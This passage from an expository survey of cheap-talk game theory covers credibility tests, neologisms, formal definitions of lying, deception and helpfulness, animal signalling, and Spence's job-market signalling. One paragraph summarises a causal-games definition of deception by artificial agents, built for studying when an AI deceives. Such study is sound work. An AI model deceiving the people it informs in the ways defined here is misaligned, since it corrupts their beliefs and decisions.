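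Experiments support each side in part. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had students in Manchester announce their plans to each other simultaneously by computer. In one game, the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player who intended to take it had no motive to mislead. The other game had Aumann's structure. When both players announced the efficient action, they took it more than 96% of the time in the first game and less than half the time in the second.

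Charness let only one player send a message, on paper, and varied whether that player wrote it before or after choosing a move. When students in Barcelona wrote the message first, they announced "stag" (labelled B) in 315 of 330 cases, and both players chose it in 282 of those. When senders had to choose first, they announced "stag" in 147 of 180 cases but had chosen it in only 84 of them.

| Game and form of talk | Both players choose the efficient action |
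|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, safe action pays the same regardless: no talk | 2% |
| The same game, both players talk | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's structure: no talk | 5.5% |
| The same game, both players talk | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's structure: no talk | 16% |
| One player talks, then decides | 86% |
| One player decides, then talks | 38% |

Payoffs alone don't explain the gap between the two experiments. When Charness used Clark and colleagues' payoffs with one-way written messages, players reached the efficient outcome in 101 of 120 cases. Simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, handwriting may feel more binding than a keystroke, or students in the two experiments may have expected different things of their partners. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but handwriting alone was not enough to make speakers keep their word. In a prisoner's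 dilemma with the same kind of forms, they kept only 7 of their 71 promises to cooperate. The experiments do show that Aumann's conclusion is too strong as a general prediction, and that the order of speaking and deciding matters, much as Farrell expected.

The difference between the two tests also matters for competition law. When one of two rival firms says "you cut your output, and I'll cut mine", the proposal can be self-committing if each firm would respond to cheating by returning to full competition. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat also wants its rival to cut back. Aumann's view implies that such talk is harmless. Farrell and Rabin point out that antitrust law treats it as dangerous, and they think the law is probably right.

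Both tests apply to one speaker at a time, and two credible messages can conflict. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. If they announce their favourites simultaneously, both messages are self-signalling and self-committing, but the couple still don't know where to meet. *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (Jamison, 2012) gives a more optimistic result for players who can keep talking. In its model, an announcement counts only if it is close to a best response to what the speaker expects the others to do or to what they have been announcing. If the conversation settles, it does so on a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their action alone. If the players also avoid ways of talking that can only do worse than some alternative, that equilibrium is efficient.

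Jamison reaches this result partly by assuming that players cannot ignore talk that would help them, which rules out babbling. Farrell and Rabin accept that assumption for people who share a language. But they reject the general conclusion about efficiency, because players who prefer different equilibria can lose much of the gain from coordination by arguing over which one to play.

### New words and the right to silence

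The two tests apply to messages with a known meaning. Farrell and Rabin state this as the "rich-language assumption", which is that the players share a language in which the speaker can express any relevant claim. The listener may therefore disbelieve a message but will understand it. In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb adds a related requirement to the definition of equilibrium, that messages must convey information through their literal meaning.

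Farrell used the assumption to construct a test for whole equilibria in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). Take an equilibrium and a message that nobody sends in it, which Farrell calls a neologism. Its literal meaning is "I am one of these types", where a type is whatever the speaker knows about themselves. Lai and Lim give the conditions under which it is credible:

- Every type that the message names would do strictly better than in the equilibrium if the listener believed it.
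- No other type would do better by sending it.

An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists. The babbling equilibrium in the first version of Sally's game is not neologism-proof. If Sally's ability is high, she would gain 2 by convincing Rayco of it, but if it is low, she would lose the job that suits her, so Rayco should believe her when she says "my ability is high".

Farrell and Rabin reject the simpler rule that people will communicate as much as their incentives allow, and their right-to-silence game shows why. Sally now knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for either task, or hire her as a better-paid manager and let her choose.

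| What Sally knows | Job 1 | Job 2 | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 is worth doing | 2, 5 | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |
| Task 2 is worth doing | 1, −2 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

In one equilibrium, Sally reveals the right task before Rayco hires her, and she gets 2 while Rayco gets 5. In another, she reveals nothing. Rayco then expects only 3/2 from guessing a job, so it makes her manager and each gets 3. Sally could upset the first equilibrium by saying, "I won't tell you." If Rayco understands this literally, it makes her manager, which she prefers whatever she knows. The refusal is therefore a credible neologism, and full revelation is not neologism-proof. The equilibrium survives only if Rayco takes even the refusal as a report that one particular task is worth doing. Rayco would like to commit to giving her Job 1 unless she asks for Job 2, but once she has refused to answer, it expects to earn more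 by making her manager.

Lai and Lim tested a game with this structure in the laboratory. Speakers could say "my type is s" or "my type is t", and in some sessions also "I won't tell you my type". Full revelation was more common when the third message was unavailable. It was also more common in a second game, where the refusal was not credible because the payoffs made it attractive to only one of the two types. These results roughly match the predictions of Farrell's test.

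A serious weakness of the test is that it can reject every equilibrium of a game. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) discusses an example of Farrell's with two types of speaker, here called A and B. The listener can treat the speaker as an A, as a B, or as someone of unknown type, and the speaker's payoffs are as follows:

| Speaker's type | Treated as A | Treated as B | Treated as unknown |
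|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The only equilibrium here is babbling, in which the listener learns nothing about the speaker's type. The message "I am an A" passes Farrell's credibility test because it would raise an A's payoff from 0 to 2 and lower a B's from 2 to 1. But once the As send it, the listener can infer that anyone who stays silent is a B, and silent Bs get 0. The Bs then do better by claiming to be As too, so the message no longer identifies the As. Farrell's test doesn't account for this because it updates how the listener interprets the new message but not how the listener interprets silence.

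The test also rules out too much in the game of the adviser and the saver. With a bias of 0.1, the saver invests either 0.15 or 0.65 in the most informative equilibrium. Suppose the adviser can also send a new message, "the best share is above 0.63". A saver who believed it would invest about 0.82. Advisers prefer that to 0.65 exactly when the best share is above 0.63, so the neologism is credible and the equilibrium fails the test. Babbling fails too, so no equilibrium passes and the test makes no prediction.

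### No incentive to separate

*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposes a weaker test that at least one equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel model always passes. An equilibrium satisfies "no incentive to separate" if a speaker in the lowest state would do at least as well by keeping to the equilibrium as by proving the state to the listener, if it were possible to prove it.

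Suppose the saver should invest nothing. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 would like an investment of 0.1. If the adviser proves the truth, the saver invests 0 and the adviser's loss is 0.1², or 0.01. Under babbling the saver invests 0.5 and the adviser's loss is 0.16, so the adviser would rather prove the truth and babbling fails. In the two-interval equilibrium the saver invests 0.15 and the adviser's loss is 0.0025. This equilibrium passes because the adviser does better than by proving the truth.

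The interval formula from the previous section shows why the test selects the equilibrium with the most intervals. The lowest speaker's ideal action is b, and proof would lead to 0, which is b away. The equilibrium action ℓ₁/2 is no further from the ideal as long as ℓ₁ is at most 4b. Substituting the formula for ℓ₁ gives

[1 − 2b·N(N − 1)] / N ≤ 4b, or 2b·N(N + 1) ≥ 1,

which is exactly the condition under which one more interval will not fit. With b = 0.04, for instance, the three-interval equilibrium fails and the four-interval one passes. Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with the largest possible number of actions always passes. Under a regularity condition that the uniform case meets, it is the only one that does.

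The test singles out the lowest state because the speaker is biased upwards. A listener therefore has reason to doubt a claim that the state is high, but little reason to doubt a claim that it is as low as possible. Any equilibrium that fails this test also fails Farrell's, because there is a credible neologism of the form "the state is below such-and-such". In the babbling example, it is "the best share is below 0.2". Farrell's test also admits neologisms at the top of the scale, such as the adviser's "above 0.63", and these eliminate the remaining equilibria.

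Chen and colleagues also derive their rule from slightly altered versions of the game. In one, there is a small chance that the speaker always tells the truth and a small chance that the listener believes everything. In another, lying slightly lowers the speaker's payoff, and lowers it more the further the message is from the truth. As these chances or losses shrink to zero, the equilibria they study approach only cheap-talk equilibria that satisfy the rule. This holds only if speakers in higher states never send lower messages. Without this restriction, the variant with honest speakers can approach any cheap-talk equilibrium, including babbling, if there are only finitely many states, messages and actions. *Private Languages* (2026) finds a related effect when the speaker has a private reference point and loses some payoff by departing from it. In the equilibria it studies, reports do not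 approach babbling as that loss shrinks to zero.

The rule needs a state that can sensibly count as lowest, and the right-to-silence game has none. Zeng proposes an alternative that compares whole equilibria and accounts for how the meaning of silence changes when some speakers defect. It favours revelation when both sides want it, favours silence when the speaker wants silence, and allows babbling in the game of As and Bs. But it cannot single out the most informative equilibrium in the Crawford-Sobel model, so for now the choice of selection rule depends on the game.

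### What the listener has to know

All of these tests require the listener to know what the speaker wants. Sally can say "my ability is high" in both versions of her game, but Rayco should act on it in only one. Rough knowledge can be enough. Suppose that, at each ability level, a fraction q of applicants like Sally want the demanding job whether or not it suits them, and the rest want the job that suits them. Half of all applicants are able and say so, and a fraction q of the other half falsely make the same claim. When Rayco hears the claim, it believes the applicant is able with probability 1/(1 + q). It prefers to give her the demanding job if this probability is at least 3/4, so the message works as long as q is no more than one third. If q is higher, Rayco won't give the demanding job even to applicants who truthfully say they are able.

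The listener must also know what the words mean, which can't be worked out from payoffs alone. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) defines a message's meaning in use as the information it conveys and the actions it brings about. A neologism has no history of use in the equilibrium, so Farrell's test has to rely on its meaning in ordinary language. Farrell and Rabin mention American visitors to Greece, where the word for "yes" sounds like "nay" and the word for "no" rather like "okay". Such a visitor will misunderstand a Greek host's answer even if the host has every reason to be truthful and the visitor knows it.

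## What makes a message honest, deceptive or helpful

A listener can understand every word and still find it hard to say what would count as a lie. Suppose an adviser says "buy" about every good fund and half of the bad ones, and a saver knows this. If good and bad funds are equally common, a saver who hears "buy" correctly concludes that the fund is good with probability 2/3. If "buy" means only what it makes probable, it means "this fund is good with probability 2/3", and an adviser who says it about a bad fund has said nothing false. By the same argument, any liar whose habits the listener knows would also have said nothing false.

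Most people would say that the adviser has still lied. To defend that judgment, we need either a meaning for "buy" that doesn't depend on how this adviser uses the word, or a definition of deception that doesn't require such a meaning.

### Swapping the words

Equilibrium behaviour can't supply the missing meaning, as Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, shows with a short proof. Take any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game and shuffle the messages, so that each old message m has exactly one replacement π(m). The speaker now sends π(m) wherever they used to send m, and the listener responds to π(m) as they used to respond to m. The new pair of strategies is also an equilibrium:

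1. Messages are free, so the speaker cares only about which actions they can bring about. The shuffle leaves that list of actions unchanged. If m led to the speaker's best action on the list, π(m) now does.
2. The speaker sends π(m) in exactly the states in which they used to send m. Bayes' rule therefore gives the listener the same belief as before, and the same action is still best.
3. If nobody used to send m, nobody now sends π(m). The listener keeps the old belief and the old response for it, so it tempts the speaker no more than m did.

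If both players swap the meanings of two messages, every state still leads to the same action and payoffs. The two lantern codes are the simplest case. In a less symmetrical case, the adviser with a bias of 0.1 can truthfully say either "the best share is below 0.3" or "the best share is above 0.3". If the two players swap these sentences, every statement the adviser makes is false, but the saver still invests 0.15 or 0.65 in the same states as before. Sobel shows that every informative equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel model has a version in which the speaker always lies, and another in which the speaker always tells the truth, though not the whole truth, by naming the interval that contains the state.

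A shared language makes the truthful version more natural but doesn't guarantee it. Two people can agree on what the words mean, predict each other's behaviour correctly, and still not use the words in the accepted way. Sobel describes a result from joint work with Navin Kartik in which messages run from low to high, speakers in higher states never send lower messages, and listeners never respond to a higher message with a lower action. Once the players have repeatedly discarded strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, only one equilibrium remains. In it, speakers use only the highest messages, so they all exaggerate, but listeners aren't fooled.

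### Lying, deception and damage

Sobel therefore adds accepted meanings to the game as a separate ingredient. For every set of states there is a message that both players understand as "the state is in this set". The speaker is free to misuse it, and the listener is free to disbelieve it. Three definitions follow:

- A message is a *lie* if the state lies outside the set that the message names. It is *true* if the state lies inside the set, and the *whole truth* if the set contains nothing else.
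- A message is *deceptive* if another available message would have left the listener with beliefs closer to the truth.
- A message is *damaging* if another available message would have led the listener to an action that is better for the listener in the actual state.

Only the definition of a lie requires messages to have accepted meanings. Sobel's definition leaves out the speaker's intentions, although many philosophers count a statement as a lie only if the speaker means to deceive. A survey by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981), which Sobel cites, used eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected what people called a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The drawback of Sobel's simpler definition is that ironic remarks usually count as lies.

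"Closer to the truth" needs a precise test. Write μ(·|m) for the listener's belief after message m. In state θ, m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the listener still thinks θ possible, such that

μ(·|m) = p · μ(·|n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1 and ρ(θ) = 0.

Here ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability. The belief after m therefore mixes the belief after n with probability placed only on false states. Equivalently, when the speaker switches from n to m, no state loses a larger fraction of its probability than the true one.

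The think tank from the game of two reforms counts as deceptive under this test, even though the lawmaker knows exactly how it behaves. When reform 1 is the good one, the think tank still recommends reform 2 a third of the time. The lawmaker then believes that reform 1 is good with probability 1/4, whereas the message "reform 1" would have made them certain of it. Their belief is one quarter truth and three quarters error, so p = 1/4. The message also harms the lawmaker, who passes the bad reform half the time and loses 1/2 on average, when the honest message would have earned them 1/3.

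This answers the puzzle about the fully expected lie. Knowing the think tank's habits makes the lawmaker's beliefs right on average over many recommendations, but they can still be less accurate than they could have been in this case. Sobel compares m with other messages the speaker could have sent, not with what the listener believed beforehand. If he used the listener's prior belief as the baseline, a speaker could count as deceptive even when the listener ignores everything they say. Under Sobel's definition, a speaker can't deceive such a listener and always has at least one message that doesn't deceive.

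A speaker can lie without deceiving anyone, and can deceive without lying. Suppose that referees call an average candidate "good", a good one "excellent" and an excellent one "exceptional", and every employer knows they do this. The referees lie in every letter, but employers learn each candidate's quality exactly. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) gives the double bluff as an example of deception without a lie. A speaker who knows that the listener distrusts them says, truthfully, that a road is dangerous, so that the listener will think it safe.

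A message can do harm without being a lie or a deception. Suppose the best share is 0.35 and the adviser with a bias of 0.1 truthfully says "above 0.3". The saver invests 0.65 and loses 0.09. Had the adviser said "below 0.3", the saver would have invested 0.15 and lost only 0.04. But "below 0.3" would have led the saver to rule out the actual best share, so the smaller loss isn't evidence that the true message was deceptive. The true message does this kind of harm whenever the best share is between 0.3 and 0.4. The saver accepts this because the alternative is babbling, which leads to a larger average loss.

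### When deception has to hurt

A message that moves beliefs away from the truth doesn't always lead to a worse decision. Suppose a hiker is looking for a hut that lies to the north. Walking towards the hut is worth 1, walking at right angles to it 1/2, and walking away from it 0. One message leaves the hiker thinking that the hut is in the north with probability 0.45 and in the south with probability 0.55, so the hiker walks south and gets 0. A second message leaves the hiker with a belief that gives equal weight to the first one and to the false belief that the hut is in the east. The hiker now thinks east has probability 0.5, so the hiker walks east and gets 1/2. The second message is deceptive by Sobel's test, but it leaves the hiker better off than the first.

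Sobel finds two conditions that exclude cases like this. The first is that each state has its own single right action and every other action gives the listener nothing. Under this condition, for every deceptive message there is another that would have served the listener at least as well. The hiker example doesn't meet the condition, since walking at right angles gives the hiker some payoff.

The other condition concerns the beliefs. A message m is *strongly* deceptive if some other message n would have moved the listener from the belief after m straight towards certainty about the true state:

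μ(·|n) = p · μ(·|m) + (1 − p) · (certainty that the state is θ).

If m is strongly deceptive and none of the listener's best actions after m is still best after n, then m harms the listener, whatever their payoffs. This is because putting more weight on the true state can only move a sensible listener towards actions that do better in that state. With two states, every deception is strong, so misleading a saver about whether a fund is good or bad is harmful whenever it changes what the saver does. With three or more states, strong deception is unusual because the three beliefs involved have to lie on one line.

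If the speaker and listener have identical payoffs, the speaker never sends a damaging message in equilibrium, because switching to a better one would raise the speaker's own payoff. In other games, a speaker may still deceive with good intentions. Sobel mentions a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis.

A lie can help both the speaker and the listener. Suppose a speaker thinks one of two states is highly likely, but the language has no word for "likely". Calling that state certain is a lie if it turns out false, but it may be more useful to the listener than saying nothing. With a richer language, the speaker wouldn't need to lie. Sobel is unsure whether statements about probabilities should count as lies, although a forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 95% and reports 5% seems clearly to be lying.

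### Fireflies and the shell game

Biologists and philosophers who study animal signals need a definition of deception that doesn't rely on accepted meanings, because signals such as a firefly's flash have none. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. In a 2010 book, Skyrms proposed a definition that uses only probabilities and payoffs. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote it in full and then criticise it in detail.

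For Skyrms, a signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deception if the speaker sends it systematically and gains by it at the listener's expense. The benchmark for both gain and expense is what each would get if the listener knew the state. Skyrms's example is a game with three equally likely states, in which the speaker's payoff comes first in each cell:

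| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The speaker sends one signal in states 1 and 2 and another in state 3. A listener who gets the shared signal can't tell states 1 and 2 apart, so they choose act 3, which guarantees 8, over act 1 or act 2, which would average 5. Skyrms calls the signal deceptive in state 2 because it raises the probability of state 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 and benefits the speaker at the listener's expense. The speaker gets 10 and the listener gets 8, but if the listener had known the state, the speaker would have got 2 and the listener 10.

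Fallis and Lewis object to this definition using the example of a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), exactly as the listener's do in Skyrms's game. The probability of the remaining wrong cup has gone up, but nobody has misled you. Ruling out any false state raises the probabilities of the remaining states. The definition also has the odd result that a shift in belief and its exact reversal can both be misleading.

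Fallis and Lewis keep the idea that a deceptive signal misleads the listener and benefits the speaker, but they redefine both conditions. A signal misleads if it makes the listener's probabilities less accurate overall. The speaker must benefit in a way that explains why the misleading signal persists, for instance because natural selection favours it. They do not require the listener to lose, since that would exclude white lies.

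In the clearest example, a speaker has only two signals, and the listener does best by learning which of three equally likely states holds. At first the speaker sends signal A in state 1 and signal B in states 2 and 3. In state 2, signal B earns the speaker 2 but signal A would earn 5, so selection gradually shifts the speaker towards A in that state. When the speaker sends A in two out of seven cases of state 2, a listener who receives A assigns probability 7/9 to state 1 and 2/9 to state 2. If the state is actually 2, the signal has lowered the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9, and the listener takes an action worth 0 to it instead of 2. Once the speaker always sends A in state 2, a listener who receives A assigns probability 1/2 to each of states 1 and 2. Like the empty cup, the signal then only rules out one possibility, so it no longer deceives, although the listener still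 gets 0 whenever the state is 2.

Their other example, an equilibrium of Skyrms's game, is less convincing. In state 2, the speaker sometimes sends a signal that usually indicates state 1. This misleads the listener, but the speaker seems to gain nothing from it, because the more accurate signal would have led to the same act and the same payoffs.

The firefly example has the same problem. Suppose that a male exploring a patch of forest would find a mate there with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. While only mates flash, a flash means a mate for certain. When the first predators copy the flash, males still trust it completely, so they assign probability 0 to a predator just when one is there. But if all predators copy the flash and males adapt, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash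 then doubles the probability that the male assigns to a predator, which makes his beliefs more accurate. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is no longer deceptive and call it sneaky instead. Sobel's test gives the same result if the predator's only alternative is to stay dark, because a dark patch would make the male certain that nothing is there.

### The witness who points the wrong way

The hiker example shows the problem with looking only at the probability of the true state. The hut is equally likely to be in any of the four directions, and the hiker meets a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses want to help and name the right direction, while one third want to hinder and name the opposite one. The hiker knows these proportions. The hut is in the north, and a hindering witness says "south".

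| Direction | Before | After "south" | After "north" |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (true) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| South | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| East | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| West | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The lie has raised the probability of the true direction from 1/4 to 1/3, because it rules out east and west. It has also raised the probability of south to 2/3, and the hiker walks south. If we measure accuracy by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true direction, the lie has made the hiker's beliefs more accurate. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all states, has risen from 0.75 to 0.89, so by that measure they are less accurate. Fallis and Lewis leave open which measure is right, since their own examples don't depend on it, but here the choice determines whether the witness has misled the hiker.

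Sobel's test avoids the choice because it compares "south" with "north". The belief after "south" is an equal mix of the belief after "north" and certainty that the hut is in the south, so the message is deceptive. It is also strongly deceptive and changes where the hiker walks, so it must do damage. This result matches the ordinary judgement that the witness deceived the hiker, and it doesn't depend on what "south" means.

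Other writers have tried to define deception by how a signal's use relates to the wider code. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that a use of a signal is deceptive if the code would break down once that use became common enough. Manolo Martínez's earlier paper, *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the flow of information. Fallis and Lewis dispute the paper's interpretation of Godfrey-Smith's proposal, but they agree that deception needn't undermine a code. Gregory McWhirter suggested instead that a deceiver uses a signal differently from the rest of the population. That describes a lone liar among honest people well, but it leaves out a population in which everyone misleads in the same way.

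Artiga and Paternotte argue instead that deception has the function of causing a false representation in the listener by imitating something else, as a stick insect imitates a branch. On this view, the predator's flash deceives because it makes the male represent a mate. But if the flash has come to mean "mate or predator", the representation is true, and Artiga and Paternotte acknowledge that their definition works only if such either-or readings are ruled out. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett have proposed ruling them out by taking a signal's meaning from the cases in which speaker and listener want the same thing. Males and mates both gain when a flash brings them together, so the flash means "mate", and predators exploit that meaning. The proposal suits fireflies, but it needs some cases of shared interest to determine what a signal means.

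### Deception as a fair bargain

All these definitions judge one signal at a time. Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that this is a mistake, because a signal makes sense only as part of a code, and a code can be a compromise between what speaker and listener want. In Skyrms's game, the equilibrium best for the speaker gives the speaker an average of 10 and the listener 8.67. The equilibrium best for the listener gives the speaker 4.67 and the listener 10. A fair planner might choose the code halfway between the two, which gives the speaker 7.33 and the listener 9.33.

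One way to implement that code has the listener perform act 1, 2 or 3 on the signal of the same number:

| State | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 2 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the state is 2 and the speaker sends signal 3, the probability of state 2 falls from 1/3 to 0.3. The signal is misleading under Skyrms's definition and under the measures Fallis and Lewis discuss, and the speaker gets 10 instead of 2 by sending it. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation when the code as a whole is an exact compromise between speaker and listener. The listener has power too, since in the equilibrium that favours them, they never perform act 3, the act the speaker wants most in states 1 and 2.

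Martínez is right that counting misleading signals doesn't show who is exploiting whom. But the fair code isn't an equilibrium, as Martínez acknowledges. If the listener responds to signal 3 with act 3, the speaker would send signal 3 every time in states 1 and 2. The fair code therefore needs enforcement, which cheap talk by definition lacks. Even under a fair bargain, a listener who gets signal 3 in state 2 is worse informed than if they had received signal 2.

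Zack Davis replies in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* that even if we concede the point about the word "deceptive", we can still make a useful distinction. Some codes arise because they reflect the parts of the world that matter to a decision, and others because they control what someone else decides. Davis imagines a health agency that advises the public against buying masks during a shortage, so that doctors can have them. Considered only as a channel from states to actions, the advice may work well, but people who took it as information about how to avoid disease would feel deceived. Applying this distinction requires knowing why the speaker uses the code, which a table of probabilities doesn't show.

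### Intention

Under the traditional definition, an agent deceives when it intentionally causes a false belief, so its reasons for sending a message matter. Fallis and Lewis set this definition aside because it excludes deception by fireflies and because a poker bluff can work by raising doubt without creating an outright false belief. The definition has been harder to apply to artificial agents because we can't observe their beliefs or intentions.

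*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) defines belief and intention through behaviour, using causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' decisions affect the world and one another. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it chose its policy partly to bring that outcome about. A speaker deceives a listener if it intentionally causes the listener to believe a false claim that the speaker does not itself believe.

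The hindering witness fits this definition, even though the hiker gave "south" a probability of only 2/3 and knew about hindering witnesses. The hiker walks south, as they would after seeing the hut there, and the witness wanted this. The definition excludes honest mistakes and false beliefs that a speaker causes only as a side effect. Sobel's formal test would include some of these, because it depends on what effects other messages would have had, not on why the speaker didn't send them. Applying Ward and colleagues' definition therefore requires finding out how the speaker would have behaved in other circumstances, which a record of its messages may not reveal.

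### Speakers who do not know

A speaker who doesn't know whether a statement is true can hardly be lying about it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such talk bullshit and considered it a greater enemy of truth than lying, because the bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. Srivastava and colleagues tested that opinion with a model in which an ignorant adviser may have replaced an informed one who is biased upward.

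An ignorant adviser who always wants a high investment makes the saver worse off, while one who always wants a low investment can help, as in the earlier example with a bias of 0.2. With a bias of 0.1 and the same one-in-ten chance of ignorance, even an ignorant adviser who wants a low investment does harm. Under the paper's formulas, the cut between the two messages moves from 0.3 to about 0.37, but the saver's expected loss rises from 0.031 to 0.038. An adviser with a small bias already divides the scale fairly evenly, so moving the cut helps less.

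Srivastava and colleagues also consider equal numbers of both kinds of ignorant adviser. Informative equilibria then exist for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, a range in which an adviser who was certain to be informed could convey nothing in a single message. Frankfurt's claim is therefore too general for this model. However, the model assumes that the saver knows how common ignorant advisers are and what they want, and a saver who took every adviser for an expert would not have this protection.

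### What makes a message helpful

Sobel's definitions of deception and damage compare a message with others that the speaker could have sent. Helpfulness compares it with no message. If the listener knows how the speaker behaves and responds in the best way, the value of listening is

V = Σ p(m) · max_a E[u_L(a, θ) | m] − max_a E[u_L(a, θ)],

where the sum runs over all messages. The first term is the listener's average payoff when they can choose a different action after each message. The second is the most they can get from a single action chosen in advance. V can't be negative, because the listener could always take that one action whatever they heard. It is positive only if some message makes the listener do better by changing course.

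Asking a witness is therefore helpful even though a third of witnesses lie. Without advice, the hiker expects 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2 from any direction. If they follow the witness, they get 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2/3. The advice harms a hiker who meets a hindering witness, since they would have done better on average by guessing. The think tank's recommendations are likewise helpful overall, worth 1/9 to the lawmaker despite the deceptive ones.

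A few small cases show how far a message's truth, information and value can diverge. In the lantern cases, one lantern has the accepted meaning "by land" and two mean "by sea". In the adviser cases, half of all funds are good, "buy" has the accepted meaning "this fund is good", and a good fund earns the saver 1.

| Case | Is the message true? | Information about the state | Change in the listener's average payoff |
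|---|---|---|---|
| The sexton swaps the lanterns, and Revere knows it | Never | 1 bit | +1/2 |
| The sexton always announces "by land or by sea" | Always | 0 bits | 0 |
| The sexton uses the accepted code, but Revere expects the swapped one | Always | 1 bit | −1/2 |
| The adviser says "buy" about all good funds and half of the bad ones; a bad fund costs the saver 1 | Not when the adviser recommends a bad fund | 0.31 bits | +1/4 |
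| The same adviser; a bad fund costs the saver 3 | Not when the adviser recommends a bad fund | 0.31 bits | 0 |

The two advisers behave identically. After "buy", both savers think the fund is good with probability 2/3. The saver who stands to lose 1 buys at that probability, but the saver who stands to lose 3 needs a probability of at least 3/4 and never buys. The message therefore helps only the first saver, although it gives both the same information.

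Revere does worse with a message than without one only when he is wrong about the code. The formula for V excludes that case because it applies only when the listener understands how the speaker behaves. A person can't assume that they understand an unfamiliar speaker, and neither can an agent that learned its code with a different partner.

Helpfulness also depends on whose goals u_L represents. The doctor who conceals a diagnosis may believe the patient is better off not knowing. But if the patient would have spent the remaining months differently had they known, the concealment was unhelpful by the patient's goals.

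## How costs, checks, reputation and rival speakers make messages credible

The saver who stood to lose 3 on a bad fund needs stronger evidence than the half-candid adviser's word, and an adviser with a good fund would like to provide it. Costs, checks, binding commitments, the prospect of future dealings and consulting a second adviser can all make a message more credible, but each places a burden on someone.

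### Costs that differ between speakers

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can't tell which applicants are productive. Applicants in one group are worth 1 to the employer and those in the other are worth 2. Applicants can study before they apply, but in this model studying doesn't make them more productive. Each unit of study costs a less productive applicant 1 in money and effort, and a more productive applicant 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of study and 1 to everyone else.

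The less productive applicants won't study if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. With y* = 1.2, a less productive applicant gets 1 without studying and 0.8 after studying, while a more productive one gets 1 without studying and 1.4 after studying. Only the more productive applicants therefore study, so the employer judges everyone correctly by this rule.

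This works because study costs less for people with the quality the employer wants. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would face the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from how much they studied. The right amount of study also has to be available. If courses came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter the less productive group, and three would cost the more productive group 1.5, which is more than the pay rise of 1.

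Signalling can leave both groups worse off. If the groups are equally large and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With y* = 1.2, the less productive group ends up with 1 and the more productive group with 1.4. If three quarters of applicants are less productive, the wage without signalling is only 1.25, so the more productive group gains from signalling. Raising y* from 1.2 to 1.8 would cost each more productive applicant another 0.3 without sorting applicants any better.

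A costly requirement can also persist without conveying any information. Suppose productive and unproductive workers are equally common, and the employer believes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of study is unproductive. Everyone then completes exactly 0.4 units to get the average wage of 1.5, so the employer never sees evidence against the belief. Spence also shows that two visibly different groups, such as men and women, can continue to face different requirements even if their abilities and costs are identical. If one group needs 1.1 units and the other 1.9, productive members of the first are left with 1.45 after the cost of study, and those of the second with 1.05.

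Messages can also be costly to send. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models a meeting between members of two groups, each of whom chooses peace or conflict. Some groups always attack, while normal ones prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other side will choose it too. One side can send a message before they act. Every speaker, even one about to attack, gains if the listener chooses peace. If a free message made peace more likely, all speakers would send it, so free talk conveys nothing here.

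The paper then claims that arbitrarily small costs can make the peaceful message informative, provided that sending it costs least for normal speakers with a reassuring past and most for those who always attack. The printed proof has a gap, which an example shows. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for mutual peace, 1/2 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 0 for mutual conflict and −1 for being attacked while peaceful. A normal speaker then chooses peace only if the listener is at least 2/3 likely to do so. When the costs are tiny, the listener in the proposed equilibrium rarely responds peacefully, so even the normal speaker attacks after sending the peaceful message. A listener who foresaw this would attack too, and no speaker would then accept the cost of sending the message.

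### A price on lying

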